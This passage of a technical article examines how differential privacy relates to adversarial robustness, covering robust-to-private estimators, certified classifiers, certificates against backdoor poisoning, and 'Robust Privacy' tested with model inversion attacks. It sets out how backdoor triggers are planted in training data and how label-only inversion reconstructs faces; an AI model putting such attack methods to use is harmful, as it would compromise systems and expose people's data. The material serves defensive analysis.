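$$n\;\gg\;\frac{d}{\alpha^2}+\frac{d+\log(1/\beta)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}+\frac{d\log R}{\varepsilon}$$

records. The first term is needed even without privacy, and the other two are the price of it. No private method can do better by more than a constant factor.

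The general argument doesn't always give the best result. If error is measured by the worst coordinate instead of Euclidean distance, the argument still requires about d/(αε) records, plus the term with log R. Hopkins and colleagues reduce d/(αε) to about d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε) by using a particular robust estimator and counting more carefully which answers corrupted data can produce. The term with log R still grows in proportion to d.

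Asi and colleagues trace the scoring idea to 2013 work on genomic data. The two groups added the proof that robustness alone makes the answers accurate.

### When the range of answers has no limit

A pure guarantee requires the bound R. If any real number could be the answer, infinitely many answers would share the highest score, and their probabilities could not add up to 1. With δ above 0, Hopkins and colleagues can drop the bound by discarding all answers that score above a cut-off. The mechanism first checks, with differential privacy, that some answer has a low score, and returns no answer if the check fails.

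The cut-off makes privacy depend on robustness. An answer just below the cut-off on one dataset may be just above it on a neighbour, so the mechanism can return it only on the first. The total probability of returning such answers must be at most δ. The estimator must therefore be stable around every dataset on which it gives an answer, including atypical ones. The usual estimators of a mean or a covariance can meet this condition if they are adapted to reject data that look wrong.

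### From privacy back to robustness

The converse is easier, and Asi and colleagues call it folklore. Suppose an ε-differentially private algorithm gives a bad answer with probability at most β. By group privacy, changing k records can raise this probability to at most e^(kε)β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1%, an attacker who changes 46 records can raise the chance of a bad answer to at most 10%.

Those 46 records may belong to a dataset of a hundred or a million, so the protected share of a large dataset is tiny. To withstand corruption of 10% of 10,000 records at ε = 0.1, the algorithm would need a failure probability below e^(−100). Some private estimators are that reliable, though most fast ones are not. Asi and colleagues credit Georgiev and Hopkins with observing that the reliable ones are robust to a fixed share of corrupted records.

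The theorem of Asi and colleagues converts a robust estimator into a private one. Suppose the answer is a single number between −100 and 100, and a robust estimator keeps its error below some α ≥ 1 when 185 records are corrupt. The theorem then gives a private estimator with ε = 0.1 whose error is at most 4α, with probability at least 98%.

Together the two directions nearly close the circle for a single number. The best private estimator is itself robust to about 1/ε changes, so feeding it into the construction returns a private estimator of similar accuracy. Some robust estimator is therefore always good enough to start from. Asi and colleagues conclude that the smallest possible error under ε-differential privacy matches, up to a constant factor, the smallest possible error when a share of about log(n)/(nε) of the records is corrupt. (The two failure probabilities differ somewhat.)

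The general equivalence between robustness and privacy loses a factor of about d when the answer has d coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the 185 records in the example become about 9,300 of the 10,000, and no estimator has a useful guarantee when that many are corrupt. The match is still close for some problems, such as estimating a Gaussian mean.

### The cost of computing the score

Finding a score exactly requires searching through all the ways of changing the data, which is easy for a median but infeasible for most other estimators. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this search when the estimator is based on sums of squares, a technique that replaces a hard search with a convex problem that computers can solve. To learn a d-dimensional Gaussian with both privacy and robustness, their method needs a number of records that grows roughly as d², compared with d^3.5 for earlier fast methods. At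 d = 100, ignoring all other factors, that is 10,000 records instead of 10 million.

A fast algorithm may still have to be less accurate than a slow one. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, applied the construction to problems where the analyst starts with a rough idea of the answer. The best estimate is then close to the average of the uncorrupted records, so they had to recover that average from corrupted data, although the average is a standard example of a non-robust statistic.

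In Chen and colleagues' simplest case, the extra error from privacy is about d/(εn) if computing time is unlimited, and their fast algorithm adds a term of about d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)n^(3/4)). With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, these are 0.01 and 0.03, again leaving out constants. They also give evidence, though not a proof, that no fast algorithm can avoid the larger term if it has to be extremely reliable. This evidence relies on a widely used heuristic for computational hardness.

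### One source of noise for two guarantees

Estimating a mean involves only one dataset, whereas a classifier has both a training set and a query. PixelDP protected only the query. In *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) wanted to hide the training records as well, and to use the same noise for both purposes.

They added Laplace noise to the training images and to the first hidden layer. The network then trained on the noisy images and on adversarial examples made from them. At prediction time, noise of the same scale went into the query. The two guarantees use different neighbour relations:

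| Guarantee | Neighbouring inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of the training data | training sets that differ in one labelled image | the network's weights |
| Certified prediction | queries within a perturbation radius | the scores, with the weights fixed |

To get a certificate, Phan and colleagues compared the noise already present with the noise that PixelDP would need for a radius of 1. If there is κ times as much on the query, the certificate covers a radius of κ. Noise in the hidden layer gives a second radius φ in the same way. They combined the two by adding up the ε values, which gives

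$$\frac{\kappa\varphi}{\kappa+\varphi}.$$

For κ = φ = 1 this is 0.5, less than either radius alone, because the attacker's change now affects two noisy readings and simple composition adds the full privacy loss from each.

The privacy claim is less convincing. The proof treats the noisy training images as private, but the printed algorithm draws a single noise vector and adds it to all of them. Anyone who saw the noisy images and knew one of the originals could subtract that original from its noisy version to find the noise, then remove the noise from the rest. Drawing fresh noise for each image would prevent this, but the noise would have to be very large. With pixel values between −1 and 1, replacing one 784-pixel image with another can change it by 1,568 in the 1-norm. Laplace noise that hides the replacement at ε = 1 needs a scale of 1,568 on every pixel, which leaves nothing to learn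 from. A certified query only has to withstand a small change to one image, so noise suited to one neighbour relation can be much too large or too small for the other.

### Changing the training set and the query together

Separate guarantees against changes to the training set and changes to the query don't cover an attacker who makes both. In a backdoor attack, someone plants altered examples in the training set so that the network learns to react to a hidden mark, then puts that mark on a query. A certificate for the query alone treats the weights as fixed, but the attacker has already influenced them.

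*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training and prediction as one randomised mechanism whose input is a training set and a query. Two inputs are neighbours if their training sets differ in at most R records and their queries lie within a distance ρ of each other. The mechanism trains a network with some randomness, adds noise to the query and returns a label. Repeating this procedure gives the vote shares p_A and p_B. The certificate comes from applying the paper's own condition on privacy profiles, given earlier for steps with different kinds of noise, to the profile of training and prediction together.

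One way to randomise training has a simple formula. Split the training set into N parts by a fixed rule, train one network on each part, and let one of the networks, chosen at random, classify the noisy query. R changed records can affect at most R of the parts. (If the rule sorts records by their content, replacing one may affect two parts and has to count as two changes.) With probability R/N the attacker has influenced the chosen network, and the proof then assumes the worst. Otherwise only the noise on the query counts. If δ_b is the privacy profile of that noise, the profile of the whole procedure for ε ≥ 0 is

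$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\Big(1-\frac RN\Big)\,\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

For two labels and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on the query, putting this into the certificate gives the radius

$$\rho=\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1-p_A}{1-R/N}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-R/N)}\right)\right].$$

If R = 0, the last term vanishes and the radius is the usual σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With N = 100 and p_A = 0.9, the radius reaches zero at R = 40, where the attacker controls 40 of the networks and can turn a 90 to 10 vote into a tie without changing the query.

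The other way is differentially private training. At each step the algorithm picks a random batch of examples, clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. For CIFAR-10 the paper used batches of 128 out of 50,000 images, a clipping norm of 1 and noise of 3, so one image enters a given batch with probability 0.00256. Each step then acts roughly like a Gaussian mechanism with noise 3/0.00256, or about 1,170, and eight passes through the data take about 3,125 steps. With the composition rule for Gaussian steps, this gives approximate radii to set beside those for partitioned training, again for two labels and p_A = 0.9:

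| Changed training records | Partitioned training, 100 parts | Private training, eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ | 1.19σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ | 0.86σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ | none |

The comparison assumes that the two methods produce equal votes, which they usually won't. Partitioning leaves each network only 500 images to train on, and private training adds noise at every step. More passes through the data may improve the votes but also shrink the certificate. With either method, the certificate covers a few dozen of the 50,000 training records, less than 0.1%.

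The experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST started from ResNet-18, an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The certificates cover changes to the CIFAR-10 or MNIST images, but not tampering with the ImageNet data.

The paper also corrects a certificate for private training that Liu, Cullen and colleagues published in 2023. Their proof assumed that R changed examples could shift the sum of the gradients by no more than one example can. But the shift can be R times as large, so the numbers of changed records they certified were too high. The new certificates still improve on the older method after this correction, because they use the whole privacy profile rather than a bound on Rényi divergence.

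A variant covers an attacker who can only alter training images slightly, not replace them. Adding noise to the images before private training then reduces δ, multiplying it by the total variation distance between the noisy original and the noisy altered image. If the attacker moves one image by half a standard deviation of that noise, this distance is about 0.2.

Certificates based on private training require a lot of computation because every vote needs a newly trained network. PixelDP typically used 300 votes for one image, which here would mean 300 training runs. These can run in parallel, and they are needed only once per training set because the finished networks can serve every later query.

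## 2019 to 2026: what a robust model gives as privacy, and what it does not

A robust estimator becomes private only after someone adds randomness to it. A randomised classifier seems not to need this step, because a robust one already produces similar output distributions on nearby inputs. Pinot and colleagues formalised this as an equivalence in 2019. In *Robust Privacy* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues went further and used ordinary robustness certificates as a privacy guarantee. Both results depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

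### The equivalence of 2019

Researchers often measure robustness as a probability: pick an input at random from the data distribution, and ask how likely it is that some input within r of it gets a different label. For a randomised classifier M, Pinot and colleagues replaced "a different label" with "a distribution that is too far away". Write D for the Rényi divergence of some fixed order. Then M is robust with parameters r, ε and γ if

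$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,D(M(x')\,\|\,M(x))>\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } x\,\big]\le\gamma ,$$

where x comes from the data distribution. The exception probability γ is the share of inputs that may have a neighbour with too different a distribution.

The claim is that M is robust with γ = 0 if and only if it satisfies Rényi differential privacy at radius r for almost every input, meaning all inputs except a set with probability 0 under the data distribution. The proof follows directly from the definitions, as in the reduction for (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

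Pinot and colleagues expected the equivalence to let designers of robust classifiers borrow mechanisms from privacy research. They also expected that software for attacking classifiers could, with minor changes, test whether a mechanism is really private. They conceded that privacy in this sense has no clear meaning for some learning tasks.

The condition "almost every" weakens the privacy guarantee more than it seems to, because the divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Suppose a real photograph x gives "panda" with probability 0.7 and "gibbon" with probability 0.3, while a nearby image x′ that no camera would produce always gives "panda". The divergence of M(x′) from M(x) is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, so x passes the test with ε = 0.36. In the opposite order the divergence is infinite, because anyone who sees "gibbon" knows that the input was x rather than x′. The robustness definition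 does not bound the divergence in that order, since x′ has probability 0 under the data distribution. The equivalence therefore holds only if the privacy definition omits the same bound, which leaves the person with the real photograph exposed.

### Exceptions

In practice γ is rarely close to zero. In the tests of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 49% of ImageNet images had a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. For the other 51%, the label was wrong or a radius of 0.5 could not be certified. Robustness researchers routinely report such averages, but the definitions of privacy require a guarantee for all neighbouring datasets. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020), for example, states both the (ε, δ) and the Rényi definition this way.

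Both γ and δ are small probabilities of failure, but δ concerns the mechanism's random choices, while γ concerns the inputs. In a clinic with 100,000 patients, δ = 0.001 gives every patient the same allowance for failure, and the mechanism makes new random choices for each release. If γ = 0.001, about 100 patients may have no protection at all, and they are the same patients in every release. They may well be the patients with unusual records, who have the most to lose.

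Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, removed the exceptions and required the bound for every input. One of the two distances they used is total variation, and robustness in that distance is exactly differential privacy at radius r, with ε = 0 and the limit on the distance as δ. Adding Gaussian noise to the input achieves it for any classifier, with a total variation distance of at most

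$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

Nobody has to check a test set, because the bound already holds for the noisy images and the classifier only post-processes them.

They also proved that an attack within the radius can lower a randomised classifier's accuracy, meaning the chance that a single noisy run gives the right label, by at most this distance. On CIFAR-10, their networks reached more than 82% accuracy on unattacked images, with a guaranteed 45% under attacks of size 0.5 in the 2-norm. By the formula, a loss of 37 points corresponds to noise of about 0.52. Guaranteed accuracy of 45% under any such attack is useful in a classifier, but δ = 0.37 is too large for a useful privacy guarantee.

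### How much privacy the noise provides

The tight certificate of 2019 shows the same difference in scale. With two labels and p_A = 0.9, it covers changes of up to 1.28σ. At that distance, μ is 1.28, and Balle and Wang's exact condition gives δ ≈ 0.23 for ε = 1. That δ would be too large by the usual standard, even for a dataset of five people. Lowering δ to 0.00001 raises ε to about 5.9, which allows some probabilities to differ by a factor of 365.

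A classifier with noise σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.64. Hiding changes of that size with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would take a σ of about 2.4, almost five times as large. That is close to the noise that cut PixelDP's accuracy on ImageNet to 37.7%.

The certificate tolerates such a weak guarantee because it only has to keep the top label above half of the votes. An attacker at the edge of the radius may already have moved that label from 90% to 50%. Someone who sees one vote, and knows that the input was either x or this altered image, can guess x after "panda" and the altered image after "gibbon". That guess is right 70% of the time. Someone who sees the noisy image itself can do slightly better, and improves quickly with more noisy copies, because μ grows with the square root of their number:

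| Noisy copies released | μ | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 74% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 82% |
| 4 | 2.56 | 90% |
| 10 | 4.05 | 98% |

If a service published the 100,000 noisy copies used to compute a 2019 certificate, or even the exact vote counts, the query would have practically no protection from this kind of guess. Any protection from a single noisy release covers only the query, not the people in the training data, because the proof treats the network's weights as fixed.

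### What a stable label reveals

A smoothed classifier normally releases only the winning label, not the noisy copies of the input. If it could compute its averages exactly, the label would be deterministic and would always reveal which side of a boundary the input lies on, so it would not be differentially private.

Suppose a health service flags everyone aged 50 or over and uses no other information. For a woman of 58, the certified radius is 8 years. An observer who sees that the service flagged her cannot tell whether she is 51, 58 or 65. But this guarantee applies only to her. A man of 50.1 has a radius of only 0.1, and his label distinguishes him with certainty from someone of 49.9. No choice of classifier avoids this, because moving the boundary exposes the people near its new position instead.

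The radius must also stay secret. An observer who learns that the service flagged the woman and that her radius is 8 can work out that she is 58. In higher dimensions a radius reveals less, but the observer still learns how far the input lies from the boundary, or at least a lower limit on that distance. Publishing the certificate does no harm for an attacked image, but it can undo the protection when the input is private.

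### Robust Privacy

Jin and colleagues, who work at 360 AI Security Lab, accept that a label must reveal something and try to limit how precisely it locates the input. Where PixelDP derived a robustness certificate from differential privacy, they start from the certificate. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy under a classifier f if, with probability at least 1 − α,

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p<R .$$

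Here α is a failure probability, not the order of a Rényi divergence. For a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise, R is the tight radius from 2019. Deterministic verification methods can also supply R, in which case α = 0.

Their main theorem describes a guessing game. An adversary picks any x′ within R of x. A fair coin decides whether the classifier receives x or x′, and the adversary sees the label and guesses which it was. With probability at least 1 − α the two labels are equal, so the label is no help and the guess is right half of the time. In the remaining cases the guess might always be right. Altogether,

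$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\;\le\;\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha\;=\;\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The adversary's advantage over a coin toss is thus at most α/2. Jin and colleagues used α = 0.01 for their certificates, which would limit the adversary to guessing correctly 50.5% of the time. An adversary who sees a noisy image at the tight radius can guess correctly up to 74% of the time.

Within the radius, a constant label is more private than any noisy release, because it reveals nothing about which of the inputs produced it, even after repeated queries. The definition of robustness gives no guarantee beyond the radius, whereas group privacy still limits the privacy loss at two or three times that distance.

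Answers from several classifiers can together reveal more than one answer alone, though they combine differently from ε and δ. If a second service flags people from the age of 62, the woman of 58 has a radius of 4 there. Both answers together are the same for everyone within 4 years of her, so the smaller radius applies to the pair. An observer who sees both answers knows that she is at least 50 and under 62, and every further service with a different threshold may narrow that range.

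### What α measures

For a smoothed classifier, the α/2 bound is the confidence level of a statistical test, not the chance that a release leaks something, as δ can be. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random draws made during certification, any radius the procedure returns is valid. The exact smoothed classifier is deterministic, so its label either is or is not constant within the radius returned for x.

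If the label is constant within the radius, the adversary's advantage is 0. Otherwise, some x′ within the radius has a different label, and an adversary who picks that x′ wins every time. The advantage for any one certificate is therefore either 0 or one half. The theorem correctly bounds the average of this advantage, over all the certificates the procedure might have issued, by α/2.

The two readings differ for the people concerned. Suppose a service certifies 10,000 customers with α = 0.01. Up to about 100 of them may have a false certificate. In every release, an observer can tell each of those customers apart from some neighbour, while the other customers are safe. Those with false certificates are the fixed group of victims that γ allowed. Their actual number is probably much smaller, because a certificate accounts for the worst possible classifier and real classifiers are rarely that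 bad.

α also does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. For an input almost exactly on a decision boundary, the procedure should nearly always abstain, but when it does issue a certificate, the radius is almost certain to be too large.

### The label that the service releases

In practice, a service can only release a majority vote over N noisy copies, and the vote is random. The theorem covers only classifiers that give each input a fixed label, so it doesn't cover this vote.

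The gap is large when N is small. Again with two labels, if p_A = 0.9 at x and x′ lies at 95% of the certified radius, the probability of "panda" on x′ can be as low as 0.526. "Panda" is still the exact smoothed label there, as the certificate guarantees, but a majority vote over N = 100 copies then returns "gibbon" about 31% of the time on x′ and practically never on x. An adversary who guesses x′ after "gibbon" and x after "panda" is right 65% of the time, whereas the theorem's bound with α = 0.01 would be 50.5%. With ten copies, the adversary is right 72% of the time.

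The 2019 prediction procedure avoids many of these wrong labels by abstaining when the vote is close. It is guaranteed to return a label other than the exact one with probability at most α. But an observer who sees an abstention can infer that the input probably lies near a boundary. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

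Jin and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. In the experiments where they released a plain majority vote, they claimed only to measure how well an attack worked. A classifier that abstained would have stopped the attack for the wrong reason. They also point out that more copies bring the vote closer to the exact label. With 100,000 copies, the worst-case chance of a wrong label exceeds 1% only in the outermost 0.7% of the radius.

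The theorem can also be repaired for small N by certifying a margin, a variant that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* suggests against forced abstentions. For a majority vote over 100 copies to return "panda" at least 99% of the time, "panda" needs a probability of about 0.614 on each copy. With p_A = 0.9, this holds for every x′ within

$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\Phi^{-1}(0.614)\big)\approx 0.99\,\sigma .$$

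The radius shrinks from 1.28σ to 0.99σ. In return, if the certificate is valid, the total variation distance between the released votes on x and x′ is at most 0.01, which limits the leak from one release. Fresh votes on the same query would add to the leak, unless the service stored its first answer and repeated it. A deterministic verifier removes the problem, and the proof by Jin and colleagues holds as written for that case.

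### Guessing someone's age

Jin and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of 100,000 insurance records. A model based on decision trees used each person's health data to predict whether an insurer should manage them as high-risk. Its test accuracy was perfect to the two decimal places reported. The adversary knows everything about a person except their age, sees the label "high-risk" and tries to work out which ages fit.

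The attack fixes the other features and queries the model with different ages. It starts from the range 0 to 60 and halves it repeatedly until it has located the age at which the label changes, to within 0.01 years. All ages from there up to 60 are compatible with the label. Without protection, the median length of this range was 23.50 years. These are the results for a smoothed classifier with 5,000 noisy copies per prediction:

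| Noise σ | Accuracy | Median compatible range |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100.00% | 23.50 years |
| 0.1 | 99.86% | 23.42 years |
| 0.6 | 92.86% | 27.73 years |
| 1.0 | 84.21% | 29.96 years |

At best, then, the adversary's range grows by about six and a half years, or 27%, and accuracy falls by almost 16 percentage points. (The unprotected median varied slightly with σ, because each comparison used only records that both classifiers labelled high-risk.)

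Some of that gain may be matched by a loss of privacy for other people. The attack assumes that, for any given set of other features, a single age boundary between 0 and 60 separates "high-risk" from "not high-risk", so the two age ranges add up to 60 years. Moving the boundary from 36.5 to 30 widens the range by 6.5 years for someone labelled high-risk and narrows it by the same amount for a younger person with the same other features who is labelled not high-risk. Jin and colleagues measured only people labelled high-risk.

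They also report that more noisy copies improve privacy and accuracy together. At σ = 0.1, the median certified radius rose from 4.15 with 1,000 copies to 4.97 with 5,000, a factor of 1.20. The largest radius that unanimous votes can certify grows by the same factor, from 2.6σ to 3.1σ. So the larger radius reflects a better measurement of the same classifier, whose exact label hides as much as before. At σ = 1.0, the compatible range also grew, from 28.37 to 29.96 years, most likely because the classifier abstained less often near the boundary (on 3.63% of the test records instead of 8.12%), so more ages received the label "high-risk".

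### Reconstructing a face

Model inversion is an attack that tries to reconstruct what a person in the training data looks like. Jin and colleagues trained a face classifier on 1,000 people from CelebA and attacked it with a published method that uses only the classifier's predicted labels. The method starts from a synthetic face, makes small changes, and uses the resulting label changes to move the face towards the target person. A second classifier then checks whether the final image shows that person. Across 100 targets, the attack succeeded 73% of the time.

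Jin and colleagues compared their defence, a majority vote over 100 noisy copies, with differentially private training and randomised response. Randomised response releases the true label with a set probability and otherwise releases a different label chosen at random.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Majority vote, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Majority vote, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
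| Majority vote, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Majority vote, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Private training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response, true label kept 95% of the time | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, the attack's success rate fell to 4%. When the attack succeeded 17% of the time against both defences, the vote was 33 percentage points more accurate than private training. The vote did best as a practical defence against this attack.

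The result is weaker evidence for Robust Privacy as a guarantee. The theorem protects a query that the adversary does not know, but in model inversion the adversary writes every query. The attack threatens information about people in the training data, which the definition does not cover. Jin and colleagues explain the result by saying that when labels are constant near each query, the attack cannot find a direction to move in. That is plausible, but they did not certify any of these votes, and 100 unanimous votes at σ = 0.1 could certify a radius of only 0.17 in the 2-norm. They also ran the attack with its recommended settings. An attacker who knew of the defence could try larger changes or repeat each query, so 4% is not an upper limit.

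The privately trained networks in the comparison had ε between 3.25 million and 115 million at δ = 0.00001, so none of them had a meaningful privacy guarantee. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that more noise would have reduced accuracy further without removing the signal that the attack uses. They may be right about this attack. But unlike a majority vote over noisy queries, private training with a small ε also limits what any other attack can learn about a single training record.

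Jin and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not stop model distillation, an attack in which someone sends a classifier many queries and trains a copy, the student, on the answers. On CIFAR-10, noise made the student less accurate, but apparently in large part because it made the original less accurate too. Keeping the label constant around each query hides details of that query, but the student only has to learn the broad regions in which each label applies. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the number of queries instead.

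### When users add the noise themselves

In all of this, the service receives the true query, and privacy concerns only what an outsider can infer from the answer. Users who don't trust the service can add noise to their data before sending it. Under local differential privacy, each user randomises their own data, and any two possible inputs count as neighbours. The noise therefore has to cover the whole range of the data, and the classifier may no longer get the right answer.

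Zheng and Hu (2025), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, use robustness to predict how often it will. If the label is constant within a distance θ of the true input, any noisy input that lands within θ gets the same label as the original. For one feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Laplace noise needs a scale of 1/ε, and the label survives with probability at least

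$$1-e^{-\theta\varepsilon}.$$

With θ = 0.3 and ε = 2, this is about 45%. To guarantee 80%, ε must be at least 5.4 (the paper prints 5.2). The noise provides the privacy here, and the classifier's robustness determines how much accuracy is left.

The shape of the noise makes a large difference. A piecewise mechanism can release any value in the range, but the density is e^ε times higher in a window around the true value. For the same θ and ε, Zheng and Hu calculate a probability of 86% for this mechanism, 63% for randomised response over 100 levels and 46% for Laplace noise, all apparently rounded up. No mechanism was best for every θ and ε.

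The result weakens quickly when several features are noisy. Each feature needs its own noise, so the ε values add up and the probabilities of staying within the limit multiply. One test used handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. If each of the 49 pixels stays within its limit with probability 0.86, all of them do so only 0.06% of the time. With probability 0.99 per pixel, this rises to 61%. The true accuracy can be far higher, since a classifier may still be correct when one pixel changes a lot if the others change little.

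Zheng and Hu tighten the bound by replacing the single radius with a box, with a separate range for each feature. For one 79-year-old in a stroke dataset, a logistic regression gave the same prediction for every body-mass index and for every age in the top 37% of the scale. Noise on the body-mass index therefore cannot change the prediction as long as the released value stays within the scale, so the guarantee depends only on age. The predicted accuracy matched simulations closely for the logistic regression, but less closely for a random forest, whose decision regions fit a box less well.

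They test each candidate radius on random points, about 18,000 per radius in one example, and accept the radius if nearly all the points get the original label. This works for any classifier, but it is weaker than a certificate. In that example, up to 2% of the region may have a different label. The calculation also treats noisy inputs as evenly spread over the region, but most mechanisms concentrate them near the true value, so the guarantee may be slightly too optimistic if the points with a different label lie there.

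Zheng and Hu also relax the privacy requirement to improve accuracy. In one variant, the mechanism adds noise with probability 1 − δ and otherwise sends the true data. The probability of keeping the right label then rises from ρ to δ + (1 − δ)ρ. In their test on bank customers, they set δ to 0.1. This raises a guarantee of 50% to 55%, but one customer in ten sends their real age and salary to a service they don't trust.
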